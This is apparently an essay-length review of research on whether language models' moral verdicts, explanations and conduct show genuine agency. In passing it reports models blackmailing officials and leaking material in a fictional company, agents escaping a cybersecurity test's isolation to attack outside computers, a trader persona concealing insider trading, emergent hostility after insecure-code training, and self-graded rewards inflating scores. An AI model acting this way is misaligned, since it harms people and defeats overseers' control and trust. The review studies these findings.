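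Lindsey also checked whether the inserted patterns just made the model more likely to answer yes to anything, and found no such effect on unrelated questions. But the ability was unreliable. In one trial with the concept of the ocean, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the insertion.

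In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had also inserted the concept of bread into its activity before the reply, it was more likely to say the word was intentional. Inserting a different concept, or inserting bread only after the reply, didn't have a similar effect.

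So the model's answer about what it had meant depended partly on its earlier internal state. The test of the parallel and serial systems checks for this kind of dependence. However, when the model accepted the word, it also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. The same reply could therefore be right that an internal state was present but wrong about where it came from.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes later work on these results. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the insertion experiment in models whose parameters are public, and investigated whether a model might detect an insertion only because the change makes the text it is reading look improbable. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect insertions with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in their training, without false alarms. Training can evidently make this ability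 much more reliable, but a model that can name an inserted concept may still be unable to identify which of several considerations led to a verdict.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a band of a model's middle layers contains a set of internal states that the model can report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare this set to the "global neuronal workspace", which, in their theory of consciousness, makes information available throughout the brain. Whether or not a model is conscious, the finding suggests that it can put some of its states into words and not others. A model's explanation of its verdict would then be more trustworthy if the relevant considerations were among the states it can report. The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition may be an example of processing that the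 model can't report.

### People who explain choices they did not make

People's explanations are unreliable too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. As with the smell of bread, the position might have made the rightmost pair seem softer, and a shopper might have chosen it for that reason, even though all four pairs were equally soft.

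In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

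It also happens with moral opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral statements people had just rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and they often argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. They had moral opinions and could give reasons, but those reasons can't have produced their original answers. Moral dumbfounding is almost the reverse, because people keep a verdict after running out of reasons for it.

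When Lindsey tried a similar trick on models, they usually disowned the word he had put into their replies. This doesn't show that they know themselves better than people do, because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence before it, whereas both faces were plausible choices. A fairer test would be to give a model a reply it might well have produced, such as the opposite verdict in a close case, and ask why it reached that verdict.

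### Does human confabulation lower the bar?

Psychologists call it "confabulation" when people sincerely give explanations they have unknowingly made up. If people who confabulate are still agents, it seems unfair to deny that a model is an agent because its explanations are inaccurate. This reply is right that even many unfaithful explanations can't prove a model isn't an agent, since an agent can be wrong about why it did something.

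But the reply doesn't show that inaccurate explanations are evidence of agency. Even if we ignore everything the shopper said about softness, we know she is an agent because she came to the shop to buy something, examined the stockings and will pay for the pair she picked. With a model, we may have little to go on besides a paragraph of reasons. If that paragraph would have been much the same whatever produced the verdict, it isn't evidence that the model was responding to reasons.

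Perhaps people's explanations are accurate more often than models' are. We can't tell from the rates in these experiments, because researchers designed the experiments to produce errors. The situations they used are uncommon, such as a shop selling four identical pairs of stockings as if they were different, or a user including a professor's opinion in a maths question. Davidson thought people are rarely wrong about their own reasons, but he was describing ordinary life and had no measurements.

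The best comparison between people and models involves decision weights. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and the weights they use is about 0.80. The models they tested reached 0.75 with training and about 0.5 without it. Other studies have found people less accurate, so there may be no large gap between people and models for choices like Macbeth's. It is still unclear whether a model could report what moved it to blame someone, which it may not be able to express as a weighted sum of five features.

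People's reasons may also differ in their effects. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their political opinions and secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among those who had also given arguments for those answers. These arguments can't have been the reasons for their original answers, but they seem to have influenced what they thought afterwards.

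A model's reasons can have a similar effect within a conversation, because they remain in the text it uses to compute its next answer. A researcher could plant a verdict in a model's reply, ask the model to justify it, and present several related cases. A comparison group would receive the planted verdict but not be asked to justify it. If judgments of the later cases changed only in the models that had justified the verdict, the justification would have constrained them roughly as it did the participants. The effect should disappear in a new conversation unless the system had saved the exchange, whereas the participants remembered their arguments after they left.

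This kind of binding would matter more to Brandom than to Davidson, who would say that a participant was wrong about why she gave her original answer. But Davidson could accept that the argument she had made up might be her reason for holding her new opinion a week later.

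## Must a judgment guide what the model does?

A model can explain its verdict accurately and still not act on it. Suppose Claude blames the man in the tea story because he was overbearing, and an experiment confirms that this consideration produced the verdict. The man then asks for help with a note telling his girlfriend which drinks he will allow her this week, and Claude writes it without comment. Claude's reason supported its verdict and was faithful, but the verdict had no effect on how it handled the request. Anyone who thinks that judgments guide conduct will doubt that Claude had judged the man.

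### What makes a conclusion a belief

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks when we could credit a model with a belief. His main example is an AI agent that examines some software and concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A model that writes this conclusion and later writes that its analysis doesn't justify it may only be responding to two different prompts. For Agolli, the agent believes the conclusion only if it uses it as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and the conclusion guides what it does. An agent with a working hypothesis also draws consequences from it, but only to decide what to check next.

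The woman who avoids monosodium glutamate meets both conditions, because she uses her principle to reach a conclusion about the crackers and then doesn't eat them. Claude would meet both conditions only if its verdict on the man affected how it responds to his request for the note.

Agolli is mainly interested in conflicts within an agent. Suppose an evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like the agent's usually go wrong, but can't find a particular error. The agent accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion is unjustified, yet keeps the conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. The judgment that the conclusion is unjustified should itself affect how the agent reports the conclusion and whether it asks someone to verify it.

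Agolli proposes a test of double dissociation to tell whether an agent has two conflicting attitudes or expresses one attitude inconsistently. Neuropsychologists use this pattern to test whether two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. For example, one patient may speak fluently but understand little, while another understands well but can hardly speak.

In Agolli's version, a researcher alters an internal signal that governs whether the agent keeps its conclusion, while leaving the evaluator's warning and record unchanged. The agent should become more or less likely to keep its conclusion, but its assessment of its own reasoning should stay the same. The researcher then holds the signal fixed and changes the evaluator's record. The self-assessment should now change, but the agent should still keep its conclusion as long as the signal is strong.

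Passing this test would show that the two states have separate causes, but they might still not belong to a single agent. A company's sales team and its auditors also respond to different information. Agolli concedes that the states might be better described as outputs of two processes, but says his advice about designing such systems would still apply. He also accepts that nobody has yet shown that a current system works as he describes.

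### Reaching agreement by the wrong route

Agolli argues that training a model until its conclusions and self-assessments agree, an obvious remedy for such conflicts, could make the model worse. In his hypothetical example, 1,000 conclusions have drawn a warning, and 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The agent decides which conclusions to keep by using an internal signal. Its self-assessment has no access to that signal but has other information, such as the result of a fallible check.

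| What the agent does | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion and approves of it | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion but judges it unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion although the self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion and judges it unjustified | 3 | 836 |

*Agolli's stipulated figures for 1,000 conclusions.*

For each conclusion the agent keeps, Agolli adds a point if it is sound and subtracts one if it is defective, so the agent scores 95 − 45 = 50. If a rule forced the agent to drop everything its self-assessment rejects, it would lose 101 conclusions, 57 sound and 44 defective, and score 38 − 1 = 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it is wrong about most of these 101, where it disagrees with a process that has better information. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but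 not how common it might be.

Training for agreement could also corrupt the self-assessment. In Agolli's example, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion. Training might teach the agent to drop the conclusion, or to approve any conclusion it keeps. Either would earn the full reward for agreement. Agolli cites related experiments that rewarded models based on the grades they gave their own work. The grades rose without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

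The same problem would arise if a developer trained Claude until its conduct always matched its verdicts. Claude might stop writing controlling notes for the man, or it might stop finding him overbearing. Measuring agreement wouldn't show which had happened.

### Condemning an act and helping with it

The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports a conflict of this kind in GPT-5, using harmless taboo acts like some of those in Bonnay and Enguehard's scenarios. In a setting where GPT-5 could act for a user, it consistently condemned the acts but often complied with direct requests to help with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the user had an explicitly malicious intention.

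The preprint concludes that models' moral evaluations don't reliably constrain what they do. But people often disapprove of things without trying to prevent them. A hotel receptionist who sincerely thinks gambling is wrong may still tell a guest how to get to the casino, because she also thinks the choice is his. She would refuse if he said he was going to rob it.

GPT-5's behaviour could be tolerance of this sort. In the preprint's other study, the models tested condemned taboo acts slightly less than people did and were also less inclined to try to prevent them. If a model never claimed that anyone should stop the man from eating his dog, then helping him does not clearly go against its verdict. But helping is more than not interfering. The receptionist might give the guest directions to the casino but refuse to lend him money to gamble.

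GPT-5's condemnation might instead be a label that has no bearing on what the model does. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, which treats moral judgment as sorting acts into categories, notes that people rarely discuss taboo acts. They call the act wrong, perhaps express disgust, and change the subject. A model that learned from what people write might therefore learn that eating a dead dog is called "wrong" without learning much about what follows from this. The preprint also found that the models' ratings of wrongness depended on how bothersome an act seemed rather than how harmful.

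Changing the cases could help separate these explanations. Suppose the dog belonged to a neighbour who wants to bury it, and the user cheerfully asks for a recipe. A model that tolerates only harmless acts should refuse, even though the user expresses no malice. A model that merely reacts to statements of bad intent would probably help. The researcher could also ask the model beforehand whether it would assist with acts it considers wrong but harmless, then check whether it follows the policy it states.

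### Principled reasons and the choices that go with them

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared reasons and choices more widely. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz case and the trolley problem, and collected more than 600 responses. Other models then sorted the reasons into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's theory, people at the lowest stage try to avoid punishment, those in the middle follow social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles.

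To measure how closely reasons and choices were associated, Kasat and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the combinations of reasons and choices depart from those expected if reasons and choices were unrelated, n is the number of responses, and k is the number of reason categories or the number of choice categories, whichever is smaller. The result was 0.61, a strong association. But some models gave principled reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

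An association of 0.61 doesn't show that the reasons supported the choices. V could still be 1 if every appeal to human rights came with a choice that violated them and every appeal to the law came with a choice to break it. The mismatches are also hard to interpret. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their choices, because people can make the same choice for very different reasons. Heinz might refuse to steal the medicine because he fears prison or because he respects the owner's rights, so it is unclear what would make the refusal itself a stage 4 choice. The models also only said what they would choose, so the experiment compared two pieces of text.

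Kasat and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from how uniform the stages were. About 86% of responses were at stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% for people, and the average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. They argue that a system which gives identical outputs for different problems isn't reasoning about them. They suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

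But the outputs only fell into the same broad categories; they weren't identical. A judge might appeal to freedom of speech in one case and the right to a fair trial in another. Both decisions would probably count as stage 5, even though she thought about each case separately. The stage measures how abstract her reasons are, and is little evidence of whether they respond to the facts.

Kasat and colleagues report a consistency statistic above 0.90, which they calculated by treating the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. A high value means that models that scored higher than others on one dilemma also tended to do so on the rest. It doesn't show that each model stayed at the same stage across dilemmas, because the value could be just as high if every model's stage dropped by the same amount whenever the dilemma was about stolen food.

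A model learns from text that adults wrote, so there is also no obvious reason for it to pass through the stages of a child's development. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that training rewards much the same language that is scored at a high stage, and that they would need evidence from inside the models to show that no reasoning took place. A simpler check would be to change a decisive fact. If the chemist offers Heinz the medicine for free and a model still recommends stealing it because life matters more than property, the model isn't applying its principles to the facts of the case.

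Another study from 2026 or earlier, "Crocodile Tears" by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, gave four models ethical dilemmas and compared what they reported with how they chose. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, the models reported feeling conflicted and then made sweeping, decisive choices. A single firm choice is compatible with real conflict, because a juror who is torn still has to vote. But if he claimed to be torn in every trial and always voted to convict, the other jurors would stop believing him.

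### Knowing the right move and making another

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this the "knowing-doing gap". One of their examples is a game in which two players want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but didn't follow it during play.

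Confidence allows a more exact test, because it has definite implications for action. Suppose a quiz gives one point for a correct answer and takes away L points for a wrong one, while a player who abstains gets nothing. A player whose chance of being right is p should expect to gain by answering only if

p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and abstaining earns none. A model should then answer only if it is more than 80% sure. If it states 60% confidence and answers anyway, it isn't acting on the confidence it states. Agolli cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models' stated confidence failed to guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties made abstaining the best choice. He also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found causal evidence that confidence represented inside models does drive such decisions. If both findings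 hold for the same model, something like a judgment guides its conduct, but that judgment differs from the one it states.

A gap between what a model judges and what it does is more worrying when the model can do serious harm. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models access to email in a fictional company and then created conflicts over their goals. Some models blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material, although they do well on ordinary tests of moral judgment. But good scores on those tests are only indirect evidence of a gap, because the tests cover other questions. A more direct test would be to show one copy of a model the emails and ask whether blackmail would be wrong, then see what another copy does.

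A test with robot arms has a similar limitation. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, reports that the firm Robocurve asked models in plain language to carry out hazardous tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 out of 100 and never refused. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of its trials. A co-founder of Robocurve says that such models consistently refuse harmful requests in chat, but Leong gives no figures for chat, so the size of the gap between the two settings is unknown.

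Fable refused only when asked to stab a baby doll. It refused none of the 80 other requests, which included mixing bleach with ammonia. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, while that mixture gives off toxic gas, so the refusals seem to have depended on how violent a request looked rather than how dangerous it was. If Fable had written that it refused in order to prevent harm, its conduct in the other trials would have been evidence against that explanation.

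Researchers can also measure how much a model will give up for a moral reason. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game to test whether models will give something up to avoid killing animals. Some models ran over animals even when sparing them required no sacrifice, and models that did more thinking were no more likely to spare them. By itself, this shows indifference to the animals. If the same models also said that killing the animals was wrong, it would show that their judgment failed to guide what they did.

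Conduct can also be better than the reasoning accompanying it. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and notes that someone can be good at either and bad at the other. A possible example comes from Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethically difficult requests. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, OpenAI's GPT-5 family had the lowest rate of outright errors of any model family, 12.8%, while largely avoiding moral language. Three models, including one of OpenAI's, graded the answers, so the scores partly reflect the graders' moral outlook. Still, a model might respond to a moral consideration without stating a moral verdict.

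### Reasoning without starting anything

In an ordinary conversation, a model has few opportunities to act on its judgments. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that it can still respond to reasons. Every animal that can plan can also start doing things on its own, because animals had to find food and escape predators before they evolved complex thought. Language models developed differently, and can analyse reasons at length but do nothing until someone prompts them. She concludes that responding to reasons and initiating action go together in animals because of how animals evolved, and that neither requires the other.

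Sekatskaya thinks full agency requires more than responding to reasons. A full agent must also initiate action, protect its own continued operation, keep beliefs and intentions over time, and have a stable personality. She expects future systems to meet these conditions as developers connect models to software that runs continuously.

Her distinction helps here because a judgment can guide conduct without initiating it. A retired surgeon may only answer other doctors' questions, but her view that an operation is too risky will affect all the advice she gives about it. For Claude's verdict to count, Claude only has to take it into account when the man asks for the note. It doesn't have to contact his girlfriend. A chatbot's passivity therefore doesn't excuse a verdict that has no effect on what it does, since the verdict could still guide its next reply.

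### Weakness of will

People also act against their judgments. A woman who thinks she should stop smoking may light another cigarette. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or practical akrasia. She is still an agent, and few people would deny that she really thinks she should stop. So it would be unreasonable to say that a model has no judgments, or isn't an agent, just because it sometimes acts against what it says.

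But the smoker's judgment usually affects other things she does. She may hide the packet from herself, regret the cigarette afterwards and tell her son not to start. If she did none of this, and bought cigarettes every morning without hesitation, we would begin to suspect that "I should stop" was just something she said. Even when a stronger desire overrides a judgment, the judgment can still guide conduct to some extent. It is idle only if it has no influence on anything the person does.

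Agolli's example has the same structure. The agent keeps 101 conclusions that it rejects in its self-assessment, but it can still use the rejections to decide which conclusions to check before reporting them. He supposes that each check loses 0.2 points and saves one point if it stops a defective report. Checking is worthwhile for these 101 conclusions, because 44 are defective, but not for the 39 that the agent approves, because only one is. The agent does better by using its criticism to choose what to check than by ignoring it or always giving in to it.

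This suggests another test for GPT-5. Its disapproval of eating a dead dog might show in the help it gives, for example by suggesting burial or asking whether the rest of the family has agreed. If it helps just as it would with a beef stew, the disapproval doesn't seem to affect what it does. Calling the model weak-willed only restates this mismatch unless the researcher also has evidence of a competing motive. The smoker wants nicotine, and training to satisfy users might have a comparable effect on a model. If so, GPT-5 should become less willing to help as the request becomes less important to the user.

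Agolli cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who argues that acting against one's judgment can be more rational than following it. A familiar example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Many readers think he is responding to Jim's humanity, although he would never give that as a reason. GPT-5's conduct might likewise be more sensible than its verdict, if the verdict repeats a taboo and the conduct depends on whether anyone gets hurt.

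Even if a system's judgment had no effect on what it did, the system could still be an agent. A politician who condemns tax evasion and hides his own money abroad doesn't mean what he says, but he is pursuing his goals with some skill. His bank transfers are much better evidence of what he values than his speeches are.

### Inferring motives from conduct

What a system does can also be evidence of its motives when nobody has asked it for a judgment. Suppose several AI agents are taking a test of their hacking skills and, without permission, attack the computers of a company that stores the test. They might want to steal the answers or to understand how the test's scorer works. Investigators could look for evidence of the motive in what the agents did, what they wrote as they worked and the messages they sent one another.

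We can check these kinds of evidence against one another. An agent that only wanted the answers should stop examining the scorer once it has them, whereas one that wanted to understand the scorer should continue. If what an agent writes as it works predicts whether it stops, that writing is better evidence of its motive than an explanation it gives when asked afterwards. A realist about agency would still want to know whether some internal state worked as the motive. But we can test whether attributing a motive fits what the agents did, whether or not they would have called the attack wrong if asked.

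## Whose judgments and reasons are they?

If investigators conclude that the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they still have to identify what had this aim. Many agents may have been at work, but one trained network could have produced all their text while other software kept them running. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) asks what the word "it" refers to when a developer can copy a model, restore an earlier version, rebuild a conversation or move everything to different hardware.

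A link between a judgment and a justification is a sign of agency only if a single subject has both. Suppose one juror votes to convict without saying why, and another, who is still undecided, lists the points against the defendant. The list supports the vote, but neither juror has voted to convict for those reasons. A judge can make her clerk's draft her own by checking and signing it, but then she holds both the decision and the reasons.

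With chatbots, we can't assume that the model that makes a judgment is also the one that gives reasons for it. Some services switch between models during a conversation, so a fast model might blame the man in the tea story and a slower one might answer when he asks why.

### The network and the conversation

The trained network is the most obvious candidate for the subject that makes the judgments and has the reasons. Its parameters contain the dispositions behind every verdict and are the same for every user. If Claude tends to blame overbearing partners, the tendency is in the network, and the developer would have to retrain the network to remove it.

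*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for rejecting this candidate. A model is an abstract function, more like a recipe than a meal. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever the man is talking to seems to learn about his girlfriend. Its behavior also varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each chip can handle many users' conversations at once.

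Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss how they behave without settling whether they really believe anything. An entity of this kind suits the link view well, because the same conversation can contain the verdict on the man, the reason for it, and a change of mind when he adds that his girlfriend was ill for two days.

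Jonathan Birch doubts that even a conversation holds together. He argues that little connects one step to the next except the transcript and the similarity of the networks that process it, so the lasting partner users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores the results of its earlier computation and draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, the number of such links available when the model has reached the 101st token is

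8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

Each link carries 128 numbers. That quantity is weak evidence by itself, but the content of some links is stronger evidence. Researchers had a model continue a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that this representation steered the line towards that ending. A model might likewise keep representing the consideration behind a verdict until it explains the verdict, although this experiment doesn't show that it does.

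When a new model takes over a conversation, it can't use the old one's stored results, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came halfway through the rhyme, the line might end in "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin infer that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers counts one continuing thread. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also defends continuity, but does so by placing the character's mind in the conversation rather than inside any network, so several networks can contribute to it.

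For explanations, Beckmann and Butlin's view seems better. A second model has access to the first one's verdict only through the text, like a new doctor reading a colleague's diagnosis in the notes. It may agree and give excellent reasons, but it can't report what led to the original verdict. This problem doesn't arise when the same model moves to another server, because it rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states.

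### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with no speaker behind the words. The developer's instructions describe a character, and the network continues the text as that character plausibly would. The paper calls the network and its sampling software a simulator, and the characters simulacra. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own.

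"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre, because the network doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it in 20 questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well, so it can't have been thinking of one object all along.

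Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested a similar case on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt told them to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. The models' later answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option about 99.9% probability. Once a choice was in the text, later answers followed it in about 99% of cases, and so did the explanations for it.

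A model's claim that it had blamed the man all along would therefore be poor evidence of an earlier verdict. But the tea story, unlike the choice of a secret number, contains considerations that could already incline the network one way before anyone asks. The rhyme example also shows that a model can settle on something before writing it.

Role play is also harder to understand without an actor. Hamlet has reasons for delaying his revenge, but only the person playing him is an agent. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot has nobody in the actor's position. But they admit that the difference between really acting for oneself and only playing a character who does so begins to look "a little moot" once a system can send emails.

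### Characters with a mechanism behind them

Shanahan and colleagues mainly described networks that developers had not yet trained to present a particular character. Later experiments, which Beckmann and Butlin review, suggest that some characters are more than passing roles. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code never did. Other researchers traced such changes to "persona vectors", directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits. Adding activity along one direction brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it.

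Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in internal activity between roles in Gemma, compared with 19 in Llama. The most important dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to ghosts and demons.

On this evidence, Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a mind could be a stable character, either within one conversation or wherever the network produces it. They distinguish such characters from shallow roles, as when a helpful assistant plays Voldemort but still refuses harmful requests. A model that has taken on Voldemort's character more deeply does not refuse them.

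They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. They left the transcript unchanged but shifted the stored activity from the model's earlier turns by about 15% towards the assistant. When they asked the model who it was, its answer was a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a "language model" all ten times with it. This preliminary result suggests that the character depends on stored internal states as well as the text.

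Their other experiment raises a problem for this candidate. While the network processes a user's message, the activity that marks the network's character seems to represent the user instead. If so, this candidate would be a mind that is absent whenever someone speaks to it, which would be odd.

A new character also inherits the memories of the old one. After an iron rod passed through Phineas Gage's brain, people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we still think of him as one man whose personality changed. Suppose Claude became callous halfway through a conversation, and the user quoted its earlier, kinder verdict. If the character is the subject, Claude could correctly reply that somebody else gave that verdict, and nobody could hold it to commitments made before the change.

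### The system with memory and tools

List thinks that if an AI has free will, that free will belongs to the whole choice-making system rather than the computer, just as a person has free will and a brain does not. We can extend this idea to a system that includes saved notes, tools and the software that runs the model. Such a system could keep a verdict and the reasons for it after a conversation ends, and act on them the next day.

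It is difficult to draw the boundary between a model and the software around it. Shkolnikov discusses the Hugging Face incident, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into outside computers. The prompt supplied the objective, and software kept calling the model, returning results and continuing the task until it met a stopping condition. Shkolnikov therefore denies that the long attack is evidence of malicious agency in the models. If a model stops pursuing a task when the surrounding software is removed, he attributes the persistence to something outside the model.

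But that software is part of the wider system. A shop is still pursuing its money even if an employee chases unpaid bills only because the shop's computer reminds her every Monday. Likewise, the whole system might have pursued an aim that the network lacked. It is then harder to say why the system shouldn't also include the engineers who wrote the task and could have stopped it.

### Opposite verdicts on the same story

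The choice of subject affects how many agents we count. Suppose the man pastes his story into two separate conversations with Claude. In one, Claude blames him because his girlfriend is an adult and he kept nudging her after she had asked for tea. In the other, it finds no one at fault because he had seen what caffeine did to her and was only asking a question. Both explanations are sensible. Claude's verdicts did sometimes differ between van Nuenen and Sachdeva's identical runs.

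| Candidate | Count | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | One incoherent agent, or none | It produced both verdicts. If such conflicts are common enough, no set of beliefs fits it |
| Each conversation | Two agents | Each has its own verdict and reasons, and they disagree |
| A character wherever it appears | One incoherent agent | The same character both blames and excuses the man |
| A character within one conversation | Two agents | They have the same personality but reach different verdicts |
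| A role with nobody behind it | None | There are two performances and no judge |
| The system with memory and tools | One incoherent agent, or two | It depends on whether shared notes connect the conversations |

*How each candidate for the subject would count two conversations that reach opposite verdicts.*

An agent can make incoherent judgments and still be a single agent. A teacher may give the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday, and no one would doubt that one person marked it. The network's position might even be coherent if it treats the case as close and finds the man at fault 60% of the time. But then its explanations should mention that the case is close, as the teacher's should if she is torn between two grades.

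Treating the two conversations as two agents removes the contradiction too easily. If every conversation is a new agent, no conflict between conversations could count as incoherence, and a model that chose its verdicts at random would count as many agents, each with a settled view. Anyone who holds that each conversation is a separate agent needs evidence from within each conversation, such as whether the verdict on the man affects what Claude later says about similar cases.

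### How stable the verdicts are

List acknowledges that giving different users inconsistent answers would be evidence that a model lacks the beliefs and desires that intentional agency requires. He replies that some of the model's internal states could still work as beliefs, and that whether they do is largely a question for experiments.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, had six models rate the wrongness of 90 short scenarios in five separate rounds, changing the order each time. They measured the stability of the ratings with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that comes from differences between scenarios rather than changes between rounds. The correlation ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4.

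The overall figures hide large differences between topics. GPT-4 scored 0.84 on scenarios about sanctity but 0.46 on loyalty, and Gemini scored only 0.05 on loyalty. A low score can also mean that a model rated most of the scenarios alike, because small changes then make up more of the total variation. No people repeated the task in the study, so it can't show whether they would have been more consistent than the models. The models tested are also old. Still, the results support the idea of one subject with settled views more strongly for sanctity than for loyalty.

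Irrelevant changes can also affect models' judgments, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they moved their instructions. Changes of context need more careful interpretation. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with "your family". They averaged over several versions of each question to rule out effects of wording. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

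In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were about 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for family. People were therefore about as sensitive to context as the models, although most models responded most strongly to benefits. Neither result necessarily shows instability. For example, a woman who would break the law for her child but not for a stranger may have a consistent view about what parents owe their children.

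The family version also makes it unclear whose view the model is giving. A chatbot has no family, so it can only answer on behalf of an imagined person who does. Its answer might express the assistant's opinion of what that person should do, or it might be what that person would say.

An assigned role can change a model's answers without giving it the role's goal. Shkolnikov adapted a published experiment in which a model plays Alpha, a stock trader who has used inside information and must report to a manager called Amy. Under positively worded questions, telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains. When concealment forfeited the gains, a model with that goal should have become more honest, but the instruction still raised the preference by 3 points. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats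 this comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably registered the payoffs.

### An objective that belongs to the system

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. Like Davidson, he requires that the objective produce the behaviour, not just make sense of it. He knows of no experiment on deceptive behaviour that establishes agency in this sense.

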